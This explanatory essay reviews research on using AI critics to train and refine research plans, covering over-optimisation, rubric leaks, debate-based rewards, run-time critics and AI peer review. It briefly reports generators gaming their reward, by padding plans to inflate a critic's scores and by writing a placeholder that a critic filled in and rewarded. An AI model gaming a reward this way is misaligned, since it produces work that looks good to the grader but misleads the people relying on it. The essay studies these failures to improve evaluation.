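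A critic can be wrong about many plans and still be useful for training if its errors are random, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of plans. But if it makes consistent errors, such as overrating more detailed plans, the generator learns to exploit them. Training then reaches over-optimisation, where the critic's scores keep rising but a better judge's scores stay flat or fall.

In Goel and colleagues' main training run, the Qwen critic's scores rose throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the plans with the same rubrics but took no part in the training. Its scores also rose at first, but after about step 120 they no longer followed the critic's. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the critic's scores. On cost and effort, the critic's scores improved while Claude's got worse.

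The researchers therefore used the model from step 100, and the experts never saw the later plans. The curve shows one model's scores diverging from another's, and experts might have noticed a decline earlier or later. Claude's judgments are also uncertain evidence, because its overall preferences matched the experts' poorly. But its criticism about cost is consistent with the experts' low feasibility scores.

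Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give an approximation that helps explain why a weak critic may help at first and do harm later. For a small training step,

change in expert score ≈ *η* × average of (expert score × critic's advantage)

Here *η* is a positive number that depends on the size of the step. The critic's advantage is its score for a plan minus its average score for plans on the same task.

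Suppose that early in training, the generator writes two plans for a sleep study, one with a control group and one without. The critic scores them 7 and 5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, and an expert scores them 7 and 4. The average of the expert's score times the advantage is (7 × 1 − 4 × 1)/2 = 1.5, so training on the critic's scores also raises the expert's. Later, every plan has a control group, and the plans differ mainly in how much padding they contain. The critic scores a padded plan 9 and a plain one 7, so the advantages are again +1 and −1, but the expert scores them 6 and 7. The average is now (6 × 1 − 7 × 1)/2 = −0.5, so further training lowers the expert's scores.

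The critic in this example hasn't changed, but training has removed the faults on which it agreed with the expert, and it judges the remaining differences badly. Ye and Benton found that agreement between the weak critic and the expert fell during training. The formula is only a rough guide, because in some of their runs the expert's scores fell while the critic and the expert still agreed to some extent.

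### Teaching the critic with whole critiques

One remedy is to improve the critic as training goes on. Ye and Benton tested this on research plans, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator. Haiku received a proposal for an AI alignment project and had to write a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from two research training programmes. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, served as the "expert" and wrote a detailed report on each plan before scoring it.

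Training Haiku directly on Opus's scores raised the scores Opus gave its plans by 18 points. This took on the order of 100,000 graded plans, far more than human experts could read. The researchers then tried to get the same gain with fewer of Opus's critiques.

Using Haiku as the critic, with the same grading instructions, recovered 39% of the gain, or about seven points, though it still relied on regular checks by Opus to decide when to stop training. Giving Haiku a general rubric based on Opus's critiques did no better, at about 35%, and giving it a separate rubric for each task didn't improve the plans at all. Goal-specific rubrics did help in ResearchPlanGen, perhaps because they contained information from finished papers, while the rubrics given to Haiku came from comments on a few sample plans.

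Changing the critic's weights worked much better. Ye and Benton trained a copy of Haiku to reproduce Opus's critiques, including the reasoning and the score, and used it as the critic. Every 250 steps, they collected new critiques of the generator's latest plans and trained the critic again. This recovered the full 18 points, and Opus graded about a tenth as many plans.

The written critiques seem important. In a parallel experiment on short stories, with Qwen3-8B as the generator, when the critic was trained only on the expert's scores, the generator over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. A critic trained on whole critiques was much more robust, and one trained on written feedback alone did as well as one trained on both feedback and scores, given the same amount of data. Ye and Benton did not repeat the comparison on research plans, and they ran each method only once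 or twice.

The lighter of the two versions used a tenth of the original number of critiques, but it still needed 3,000 to start and 1,500 more at each update. At half an hour each, the first 3,000 alone would take human experts 1,500 hours.

It is also unclear how much of the 18-point gain reflects better plans. Opus both supplied the critiques and measured the result, so the gain may include features that Opus rates highly but that wouldn't help anyone run the experiment. If training directly on Opus's scores led to over-optimisation against Opus, this measure couldn't detect it. "Full recovery" therefore means that Opus rated the results of a cheaper method equally highly. A fairer test would have alignment researchers compare the plans without knowing which model wrote them.

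### Rubrics that give away their answers

A rubric can also reward a plan for repeating the goal. If the goal for the sleep study limits the trial to one term, and a rubric item checks for that limit, a generator may earn the point by restating it. An item that requires a comparison group is a better test of planning if the goal doesn't mention one.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, measured how often this happens by asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash whether each rubric item could be inferred from the question alone. The answer was yes for 31.29% of items in the machine learning part of ResearchPlanGen, 34.10% in the preprint part, and 3.73% in their own dataset, PaperGym-20k. For PaperGym-20k, they wrote each question using only the source paper's goal and background, then ranked the criteria against an answer drawn from that paper's method and experiments. DeepSeek also wrote the PaperGym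 criteria, so an independent check would be more convincing.

These leaks are sometimes justified, because a critic should mark down a plan that ignores a stated constraint. Goel and colleagues also tried to prevent easy points by including guidelines against plans that claim to handle something without explaining how. Still, their experts saw the largest improvement in meeting the goal's requirements, as one would expect if much of the reward came from items that restate the goal.

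Wang and colleagues also trained the small Qwen3-1.7B on their own PaperGym dataset and, separately, on RubricHub Science, where 17.39% of items leak. A model judge compared plans from both trained versions and the untrained model. It chose the PaperGym version's plan 58.1% of the time, the RubricHub version's 28.2% and the untrained model's 13.7%. This doesn't isolate the effect of leaks, because training on PaperGym's computer science papers may also have helped with the machine learning goals used in the test. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on ResearchPlanGen for comparison.

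Their other change gives the generator more than a single score to learn from. First, a copy of the model reads the rubric along with the plan that the generator is writing, and predicts each next word. The generator, which can't see the rubric, learns to make similar predictions. It is then trained on rubric scores. For Qwen3-8B, the average over five benchmarks was 33.74 before training, 35.86 after training on scores alone and 38.55 after both stages. On a benchmark of experimental design, these figures were 17.03, 19.17 and 21.88. A model did all the scoring, but the results support the view that a generator trained only on a single score misses much of what it could learn from a critic.

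### A panel of critics

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) uses several critics to try to make the reward harder to exploit. The generator, Qwen2.5-14B, receives a research question taken from a paper and proposes an idea. The reward is 1 if the idea matches that paper's core method and 0 otherwise. Two analysts compare the idea with the paper's abstract and challenge each other's conclusions, and an evaluator gives the verdict. All three are copies of the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with different instructions.

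With an earlier critic, the generator learned to write a placeholder where its answer should have been. The critic had the paper's abstract, which made its task easier but also let it fill in the missing idea as it reasoned. It then found that this idea matched the paper and gave the full reward.

The researchers compared designs on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled as matching or not. Precision and recall are defined as for lists of faults, but applied to accepted ideas. A single critic had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.49, while the final panel had 1.00 and 0.30. In an earlier design with four roles, adding another analyst and another critic raised precision to 0.924 and cut recall to 0.200. Adding analysts didn't always have this effect, since three analysts with an evaluator had slightly lower precision than two (0.962) and higher recall (0.372).

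Salimi and colleagues accept the lower recall because rewarding a bad idea teaches the generator to repeat it, while failing to reward a good one mostly slows learning. OpenAI researchers working on code review similarly concluded that training can tolerate more false alarms than people can. But the perfect precision is uncertain, because the published accuracy and recall imply that the panel accepted only about 17 of the 177 ideas in each run. Seventeen correct acceptances are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, which is no better than the single critic's 15%. Salimi and colleagues had also used the same 177 ideas to choose among more than fifty sets of instructions, so some of the success may be specific to those ideas.

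Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one on novelty (3.43 vs. 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 vs. 2.93), but slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 vs. 3.29). The trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it judged most novel, so its scores reflect both training and selection.

We also learn little from the panel about how to criticise a full plan. It was told to ignore datasets, measures and experimental set-ups, where many of the flaws in research plans occur. It also rewards a match with one paper, so a different idea earns nothing even if it might work better.

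### From preferred plans to results

Experts judge a plan partly by what they can see in it and partly by predicting how it would turn out. They can see whether a plan respects its constraints and tests rival explanations, and they judged the trained model's plans better on both counts. The 73.4% for expected outcomes is a prediction that nobody has checked against results. It also assumes that someone carries out each plan exactly as written, which is less likely for the plans that experts found more complicated and less clear.

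Running both plans for each goal would test the prediction. If the trained model's plans led to better results for 70% of goals, about 47 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level. If the figure were 60%, the test would need about 194 pairs, or 388 research projects. A smaller trial could still show how often researchers finish the more complicated plans and which extra steps they drop.

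## Does a critic at run time improve research plans?

A critic at run time can stop a badly designed study before anyone pays for it, but there is little evidence that it makes research plans better on average. In HeurekaBench, the experiment that tests this most directly, criticising a plan before carrying it out lowered the quality of the final answers. Other researchers removed the critics from larger systems and saw results get worse, but they removed other components at the same time.

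### Where working systems place the critic

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that proposes hypotheses and research plans for a scientist's goal. *Nature* published an article on the system on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia. As Google DeepMind (2026) describes it, one agent generates hypotheses and another groups similar ones. A *reflection agent* then reviews the hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty, and a *ranking agent* compares them in pairs in a tournament. Google Cloud's product documentation, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, lists safety instead of novelty among the reflection agent's checks.

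The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If proposals A and B have ratings *R*A and *R*B, then

A's expected chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

A proposal rated 400 points above its rival should win about 91% of the time, and a less likely win earns more points. The ratings only compare proposals with each other. If every plan for the sleep study lacked a control group, the tournament would still produce a winner, which might simply be the best-written plan. A rising rating also shows only that the ranking agent prefers the newer proposals.

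*SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a similar ranking step. A model ranks the ideas in a batch against each other because its absolute scores drift from run to run. With *n* ideas in the batch, each rank becomes a score of (*n* + 1 − rank)/*n*, so the best of eight gets 1 and the worst gets 1/8. The overall score weights novelty at 0.30, feasibility and impact at 0.25 each, and specificity at 0.20. The system then rewrites promising ideas to improve the weakest of these four. This critique is thin, since a low rank for feasibility doesn't show what makes the idea infeasible.

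SciDER's critic proper runs later, after the system has analysed the data and again after it has run experiments. It assesses accuracy, completeness and neutrality, and for each it returns a confidence between 0 and 1 and a patch (a written instruction for what to change). It also returns an overall verdict of pass or revise. The verdict isn't final until an expert approves it or, if no expert is available, until another agent has checked the critic's claims against the files in the workspace. By default, the system allows two retries.

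Such a check might have caught the false alarm about the sleep questionnaire, if the study validating it on students was among the files. But checking a criticism can take more work than making it. In the recorded runs that Lin and colleagues released for training other models, an approval run averages about 79,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a critic run averages 43,000.

In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a critic reviews each proposal before the experiment runs. The система, AgentX-Model, proposes and tests changes to a business's recommendation models. An agent called the Assembler writes each proposal, and an Auditor, working in a separate context, checks whether the proposed change, the starting code and the evaluation could together answer the research question. The Assembler then fixes the most important problem and resubmits. Any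 edit after approval requires another review.

In one case, one of a model's predictions was biased, but the draft proposed correcting a different one. The Auditor found the mismatch by reading the earlier experiment's report and code, and one revision fixed it. About 20 minutes passed between the first review request and the final proposal.

In another case, the draft proposed to combine two successful models by adding a component of the first to the second. The Auditor found that the second model already had it, so the experiment would have tested nothing new. The Assembler then chose a different component but put it in the wrong place. It also planned to check only that the component was active, without requiring the model's predictions to improve. A second review caught both faults. This took about 27 minutes, far less than a pointless experiment might have taken.

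Both original drafts had passed the automated checks, which could confirm that a reference to code existed but not that the code was relevant. These cases illustrate well what a critic can do when it can inspect the material a plan depends on. But two selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often the Auditor raises false alarms or delays a sound proposal. Yang and colleagues also report that 560 of 636 completed experiments beat their business baselines, but every proposal needed the Auditor's approval, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison.

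### Criticising the plan or the finished analysis

*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) compares a critic of the plan with a critic of the finished work. It uses Biomni, an agent that receives a dataset on gene activity in single cells and an open-ended question about it, then plans an analysis, runs it and writes an answer. One question is how the proportions of cell states change after chemotherapy for neuroblastoma, a cancer.

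GPT-4o breaks the answer and the published finding into separate facts, compares them and scores the answer from 1 to 5. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this judge by asking 11 experts to score 25 of the answers. The experts' median score was within one point of GPT-4o's on 24 of the 25.

The researchers ran Biomni on 50 questions without a critic, with a critic that read the initial plan, and with a critic that read the analysis when Biomni was ready to stop. The plan critic could ask for changes to the plan, and the end critic could propose a new workflow to supply whatever was missing. Both conditions used two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The table groups the questions by their score without a critic into high (above 4), middle (above 2, up to 4) and low (2 or below).

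| Model and questions | Number of questions | No critic | End critic | Plan critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, high | 4 | 4.55 | 4.85 | 2.00 |
| GPT-OSS, middle | 16 | 2.79 | 2.98 | 2.44 |
| GPT-OSS, low | 30 | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
| GPT-OSS, all | 50 | 2.04 | 2.49 | 1.91 |
| GPT-OSS, all, mean of three runs | 50 | 2.08 | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3, high | 4 | 4.67 | 3.64 | 3.15 |
| Qwen3, middle | 13 | 2.66 | 2.09 | 1.92 |
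| Qwen3, low | 33 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3, all | 50 | 1.86 | 1.81 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3, all, mean of three runs | 50 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.56 |

Panigrahi and colleagues report that a critic can improve poor answers from open models by up to 22%. This matches GPT-OSS's rise from 2.04 to 2.49 with the end critic in a single run. Over three runs, the rise was about 15%, which still brought GPT-OSS close to Claude Sonnet 4's score of 2.58 without a critic. The end critic also improved Qwen3's worst answers, but it made the better ones worse, and Qwen3's average fell.

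The plan critic lowered both models' average scores. Panigrahi and colleagues report drops of 0.13 points for GPT-OSS and 0.19 for Qwen3, although the scores in their table imply 0.21 for Qwen3. Over three runs, the drops were 0.16 for GPT-OSS and 0.29 for Qwen3.

With GPT-OSS, the plan critic seems to have spoiled more good answers than the end critic and repaired fewer poor ones. Of the 20 answers that had scored above 2, the plan critic lowered the scores of 12 by more than half a point, and the end critic lowered 5 by that much. Of the other 30, the plan critic raised the scores of 7 by more than half a point, and the end critic raised 10.

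### Why criticising a plan might hurt

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that early feedback can disrupt the agent's line of reasoning. More specific explanations are possible, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The plan critic knows less than the end critic. Before Biomni opens the neuroblastoma dataset, Biomni and the plan critic might not know how many patients gave samples both before and after chemotherapy, so a request for a paired comparison could be excellent advice or impossible to follow. After the analysis, the end critic can see what the data allowed and which part of the question the answer missed.

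Biomni can also correct its own plan as it works, because it sees error messages and intermediate results. A plan critic may therefore point out faults that Biomni would have fixed anyway, while its mistaken comments may send the analysis in the wrong direction from the start. This matters less for the sleep study, which takes a term and can't be rerun quickly, so a fault that survives planning will probably survive the trial too.

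The scoring may also favour the end critic. GPT-4o counts a fact as fully present only if the answer supports it with figures or labels from the dataset, so an answer with the right biology but no figures can score only 2. An end critic can raise that score by asking for the missing figures. This correction is useful, but it is weak evidence that critics can improve a study's design. The end critic can also trigger another full round of analysis, so some of its benefit may come from the extra computing.

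The apparent harm to good answers may be partly regression to the mean. Panigrahi and colleagues grouped the questions by their scores in one run. A question that scored above 4 in that run probably had some luck, so its score would tend to fall in any new run even if the critic did nothing. Unlucky low scores would likewise tend to rise. The researchers had three runs without a critic, so they could have grouped the questions by one run and measured changes from another.

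Regression to the mean can't explain the lower overall averages, but those averages depend on very few questions. With the plan critic, GPT-OSS lost a total of about ten points on its four best answers and about six on the middle group, and gained nine on the low group. If the four best answers had kept their scores, its average would have risen slightly. Across all 50 questions, 17 answers got worse by more than half a point and 11 got better. If each of those 28 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

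The drop appeared with both models and persisted over three runs, so it is probably real for these questions. It is much less certain that it would appear with other questions, because all 50 come from 12 papers in one field, and 19 of them come from two of those papers. The result is a good reason not to assume that an early critique is harmless, but it isn't enough to conclude that people should stop criticising plans.

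### Using faults in old plans to improve new ones

Critiques can also improve later plans by guiding changes to the generator's instructions. Yang and colleagues collected the faults that kept appearing in AgentX-Model's implementation plans, which set out how to build and check a proposed change. The agent that writes these plans used the faults to suggest changes to its own instructions, which a person approved. The researchers then generated new plans for the same 40 tasks with the old and new instructions.

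The number of first drafts that passed an automated check for required elements rose from 15 of 40 (37.5%) to 38 (95.0%). The share that a model judge rated faithful to the source material rose from 72.5% to 95.0%. The number of plans that left out a required mechanism with no note of the omission fell from four to none.

These improvements are large, and regression to the mean doesn't explain them because the researchers generated fresh plans under both sets of instructions. But earlier failures on the same 40 tasks had informed the new instructions. Yang and colleagues describe the comparison as a regression test, meaning a check that known problems are gone. Their usual procedure for accepting such changes keeps some cases aside, but this comparison had none, so the 95% doesn't show how well the instructions would work on new tasks.

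The automated check also tests for required elements, so an instruction to include them will raise the pass rate even if the plans are otherwise no better. The improvement is still useful. If half of all plans for student trials lack a rule for dropouts, adding "state what happens when a participant drops out" to the instructions takes less work than having a critic find the same fault every time. A critic can then focus on faults particular to one plan.

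### Removing the critics from a larger system

Researchers can also measure a critic's value with an *ablation*, in which they remove one part of a system and run it again. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, did this with a team of agents that improves machine learning models. Three analyst agents propose experiments and six others run them. The agents post proposals to a shared forum, where others can criticise them before any agent uses computing time on them.

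Gao and colleagues tested four reduced versions:

- *No feedback* disables all comments on proposals and on results.
- *No analysts* removes the three analysts and gives their work to the agents that run experiments.
- *Fixed teams* sets the teams in advance and prevents agents from reorganising them.
- *Independent agents* removes the comments and also the shared record of results, so that each agent works alone.

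Three tasks were to predict which drugs block a heart channel called hERG, how cells communicate, and how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma. The fourth was to speed up the training of a small language model, and it is the only one where lower scores are better.

| Task | Full system | No feedback | No analysts | Fixed teams | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG blocking | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.738 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
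| Cell communication | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.858 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Plasma protein binding | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Language model training | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9817 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

Removing feedback made every result worse. The largest effect was on plasma protein binding, where the system fell from the 80th to the 30th percentile of the public leaderboard. But disabling comments removed discussion of finished experiments as well as criticism of proposals, so agents could no longer tell other teams about near misses. We therefore can't tell how much of the decline came from losing criticism of plans.

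Surprisingly, on two tasks, agents with a shared record but no comments did worse than agents with neither (0.819 against 0.853 for hERG, and 0.714 against 0.784 for plasma protein binding). Perhaps a shared record leads agents to copy one another's mistakes when none of them can object. The difference may also be due to variation between runs, which can't be ruled out because the comparison gives one score per version and no measure of spread. Gao and colleagues matched the computing used for experiments but not the amount of text that the agents generated, so the full system may have benefited from more reasoning as well as from criticism.

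Station is a research environment in which six agents choose their own directions. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), the agents received questions from published papers, without the findings or web access. One question was whether an AI system that had learned to play a box-pushing game makes internal plans. Du and Chung divided that paper's answer into 11 findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

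The full system recovered 75.8% of these 11 findings on average over three runs. Without its Supervisor and Meta Reflection components, it recovered 57.9%, or about two fewer findings. The Supervisor is an agent that receives research proposals and makes the other agents follow them for an agreed period. Meta Reflection makes each agent stop every 50 steps and consider whether its work is new and important.

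This ablation removed more than criticism. The Supervisor mainly stops agents from giving up on a difficult question, which could help even if it never found a fault in a proposal. During Meta Reflection, GPT-5.5 writes every response, even for agents that otherwise run on Gemini or Claude. Removing the two parts took away a commitment rule, a regular self-assessment and some help from another model. Du and Chung did not test them separately.

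In one episode, criticism did improve the direction of a study. An agent had been analysing how the game-playing system represents walls, which had little to do with planning. During Meta Reflection it recognised this and applied the same method to the movable boxes. Du and Chung also report that 71.7% of 92 reflections preceded experiments that deepened or validated the agent's existing work. They give no matching figure for periods without a reflection, and agents already committed to a direction might well have continued anyway.

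One of the source paper's authors was less impressed by the proposals. This expert rated 24 that went beyond the paper's findings, gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused too much on minor details. So a critic can keep an agent working on its plan without making the plan worth the effort.

### What a misleading critique does

*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) tested more carefully whether a critique's content matters. The system improves short programs that control simulated machines. A critic looks at an image of how a program behaved and writes a diagnosis, which the generator uses to write a better program. In one task, Acrobot, the program must swing up a two-part pendulum.

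Wang kept the critic but sometimes gave it a blank image or an image from another program. In another condition, Wang removed the critic and the generator used the critic's calls to write more programs. All conditions used the same total number of model calls, and Wang ran each one ten times.

| What the critic received | Average calls to reach the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The correct image | 5.5 | 1.6 |
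| A blank image | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| An image of another program | 14.7 | 4.4 |
| No critic | 10.3 | 3.3 |

With the wrong image, the system took 4.4 more calls than it did without a critic. A confident diagnosis of the wrong program could easily lead the generator to fix a problem that its program doesn't have. But the difference may be due to chance, because the standard errors are large by comparison and Wang reports tests only against the version with the correct image. The evidence that correct images beat the other conditions is stronger, at least for progress during the search. Every run eventually reached the target, and the final scores with and without a critic did not differ significantly.

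The choice of comparison changes how useful the critic appears. Correct evidence saved 9.2 calls compared with misleading evidence, but only 4.8 compared with having no critic. If a study of research plans compared real critiques only with bad ones, it could make the critic look about twice as useful as it is.

Criticism also reduced the number of programs that Wang's system could test. On one task with a budget of 50 calls, it tested 27 programs on average with a critic and 48 without one. The critic still improved results with budgets of 50 or 100 calls, but with only 20 calls on Acrobot, both versions reached the target in six of ten runs. REFLEX can test every program it writes, so a bad diagnosis soon becomes apparent, whereas a generator revising a research plan gets no such correction.

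### How to test a critic of research plans

No study so far has used the most obvious test, having experts compare plans before and after a critique. HeurekaBench, AutoScientists and Station measured the results of finished work, while automated checks and a model graded AgentX-Model's plans. Even a before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough to show that the critique helped. ResearchAgent (2024), for example, regenerated whole sections after each review, so any improvement might come as much from the new attempt as from the review.

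A fair test would give the same amount of computing to fresh drafts. If a draft, a critique and a revision each cost about the same, then one round of criticism costs as much as three drafts. A judge could simply choose the best of the three. If the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, the expected improvement over a single draft is

gain from choosing the best of three = 0.85 × *ρ* × *σ*

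where *σ* is the standard deviation of quality among drafts and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. Suppose the standard deviation is one point on a ten-point scale and the correlation is 0.5. Choosing the best of three drafts then gains about 0.4 points, and a critic that gains less than this isn't worth using.

The test should also include a revision without a critique and, since critiques written for other answers can help too, a revision based on a critique of a different plan. The total improvement then splits into three parts:

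total gain = (revision alone − original) + (other plan's critique − revision alone) + (own critique − other plan's critique)

Suppose experts give the original sleep plan 6.0, a revision made without a critique 6.4, a revision using a critique of another plan 6.5, and a revision using the plan's own critique 7.0. The total gain is 1.0, but only 0.5 of it depends on the critic having read this plan. If the other plan's critique is misleading, the revision that uses it can score lower than the one made without a critique, as happened in REFLEX. The researchers should also record which comments each revision acted on, because a generator may ignore its critique and improve the plan in some other way.

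A test of whether criticism improves plans needs a judge other than the critic. A critic biased towards wrist sensors, for example, will ask for them and then score the revised plan higher for adding them, whether or not they help. A different model is a better judge, but it may share the bias. The safest choice is a group of experts who don't know which version they are reading, after the researchers have removed phrases that would reveal it, such as "in response to the review".

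A plan's length is harder to hide from graders. Most criticisms are requests for additions, so revised plans tend to be longer. Model graders tend to score longer plans higher, and experts may also mistake detail for quality. Researchers could set the same word limit for every version, as Goel and colleagues did in training, so that a new safeguard has to replace something less useful. They should also ask about feasibility separately, because experts gave the trained model's more elaborate plans lower marks for it.

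Such a trial would take a lot of expert time but would be possible. If experts preferred the criticised plan in 60% of pairs, the test would again need about 194 pairs, or about 145 hours of expert time at 45 minutes per pair. Comparing the criticised plan with each of three alternatives (the best of three drafts, the revision without a critique, and the revision using another plan's critique) would take about 437 hours, nearly twice as many as Goel and colleagues' study required.

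## Which faults do critics find, and which do they miss?

Language models can find many mistakes in method just by reading, but they are less reliable at judging whether an idea is new. Reading can't settle whether an idea will work. Most of the evidence comes from finished papers, which contain results that a research plan doesn't yet have.

### What it takes to see a fault

The faults in a plan can be sorted by what a critic needs in order to see them. The examples are possible faults in a plan for the sleep study.

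| Fault | What the critic needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | The plan | The sample is 80 students in one section and 60 in another |
| Broken constraint | The plan and the research goal | The goal allows one term, but the trial takes two |
| Statistical or design error | The plan and a knowledge of methods | There is no control group |
| Missing prior work | A search of the literature | The plan overlooks an earlier trial of the same exercise |
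| Infeasibility | Facts about people, money and equipment | The trial needs 356 poor sleepers at a college with 300 students |
| Lack of novelty | The literature, and a sense of what the field counts as new | The trial repeats an old one with a slightly longer exercise |
| Wrong bet about the outcome | The result of the study | The exercise doesn't work |

These categories overlap. Choosing a sample of 80 students is a design error if earlier trials found only small effects, but a guess about the size of the effect if there are no earlier trials.

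### Contradictions, constraints and design errors

AAAI-26, an AI conference, added a model-written review to the human reviews of its submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the system, in which a frontier model works in several stages and can search the web and run code. To test it, the researchers added errors to published papers that affected their story, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance. The system caught significantly more of these errors than a language model working alone.

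Planted errors are probably easier to find than the errors in a real plan. When an experimenter changes one passage of a paper, the new passage may contradict another part of the paper, and a critic can notice the contradiction without understanding the method. A model that omits the control group when writing a plan will usually omit it throughout, so the plan contains no contradiction for a critic to notice.

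Some evidence from research plans themselves suggests that models catch broken constraints. In Goel and colleagues' study, many rubric items restated a requirement from the goal, and the model graders missed few of the items that experts marked as unsatisfied. But the graders were much stricter than the experts, so some of the failures they reported may have been false alarms.

The strongest results on design errors come from tests on clinical trial reports. In a 2008 study, 607 human reviewers found 27% of the errors of method deliberately placed in three reports, such as flawed randomization of patients. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California has repeated the test with 15 language models, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and even the weakest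 model found more than half. In another test, on 58 trials published in 2026, the detection rate reached 99%.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. Nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the 2008 study, though this can't easily explain the models' success on the 2026 trials. The 96% figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised.

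Omissions may be harder to find. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested whether models could check trial reports against CONSORT, a standard list of what such a report should contain. The models recognised items that the reports covered well but didn't reliably detect missing items or flawed methods. Newer models may well do better, but a critic that checks a plan's contents for errors won't necessarily notice what is missing, such as a rule for students who drop out.

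A trial report also gives a critic more information than a plan does. If random assignment went wrong, the report's table of patients may show that one group was older or sicker from the start. The plan only describes how the assignment will work.

### When judges prefer the model's review

A good review has to do more than detect errors, so some researchers compare whole reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard working paper dated 22 October, uses reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before their authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of these reviews as high or very high.

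*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) covers 134 human reviews of 124 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each anonymised paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI review won in every pair.

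In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. Because all three read the same ten pairs, this is weaker evidence than 30 separate pairs would be. Human reviews got only four votes, so they won a majority on at most two pairs, and AI reviews won on at least eight. If the two kinds of review were equally good, a split of 8–2 or wider would still happen about one time in nine.

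Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges didn't have the papers, so they may have preferred the AI reviews for their form rather than their substance. King and Worthington's other checks answer much of this objection, at least for the AI judge. When GPT-5.5 also received the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The AI reviews kept their advantage over human reviews that were of similar length or had been rewritten in the AI's style. Incorrect claims were about a third as frequent in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews cited no fabricated sources.

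A preference for a review doesn't show that the review would improve the work. King and Worthington say they did not measure whether revisions based on the reviews made the papers better. A preference also doesn't show how much a review missed, because the better of two reviews can still overlook a fatal flaw. The comparison may also favour thoroughness, because the judges applied the criteria of RapidPeer, which calls for comprehensive comments. Musgrave, however, argues that the best human reviewers pick out the few points that matter most. On a plan for the sleep study, a review that raised only the missing control group could be more useful than one that raised ten smaller points but overlooked the missing control group.

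Other comparisons of reviews are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, expert scientists judged the individual comments in human and AI reviews. For whole reviews, the study reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is harder than beating just one of the reviewers, and GPT-5.2 is an older model.

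CMU's comparison of reviewing tools also shows why it is hard to name the best critic. On a benchmark of 78 papers, CMU's own tool made 4.7 comments per paper with 95.5% precision, while OpenAIReview made 18.6 with 57.6% precision. CMU's tool therefore made about 4.5 correct comments per paper, and OpenAIReview made about 10.7 correct and 7.9 incorrect ones. A researcher with time to check every comment on an expensive plan might reasonably choose OpenAIReview.

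### Prior work and novelty

*Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin et al., 2025) compared what language models and human experts focus on when they review finished papers. It labelled the points in each review by target, such as the experiment, and by aspect, such as validity or novelty. Compared with the experts, the models concentrated on technical validity and neglected novelty.

These labels record what a review discusses, not whether the review is correct. Complaints about a missing baseline and a missing ablation could both count as "experiment, validity", even if only one is justified. Shin and colleagues also point out that there was no suitable benchmark for measuring how well models assess novelty.

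King and Worthington's results seem to contradict this, because the AI reviews got higher average ratings in all seven areas, including "theory and idea". Opus 4.8 is also much newer than the models Shin and colleagues tested. But rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, so the reviews could get high ratings without judging whether an idea was new enough to pursue. King and Worthington worry about this kind of judgment too. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* quotes their warning that AI reviews could push science "toward homogenous arguments and conclusions".

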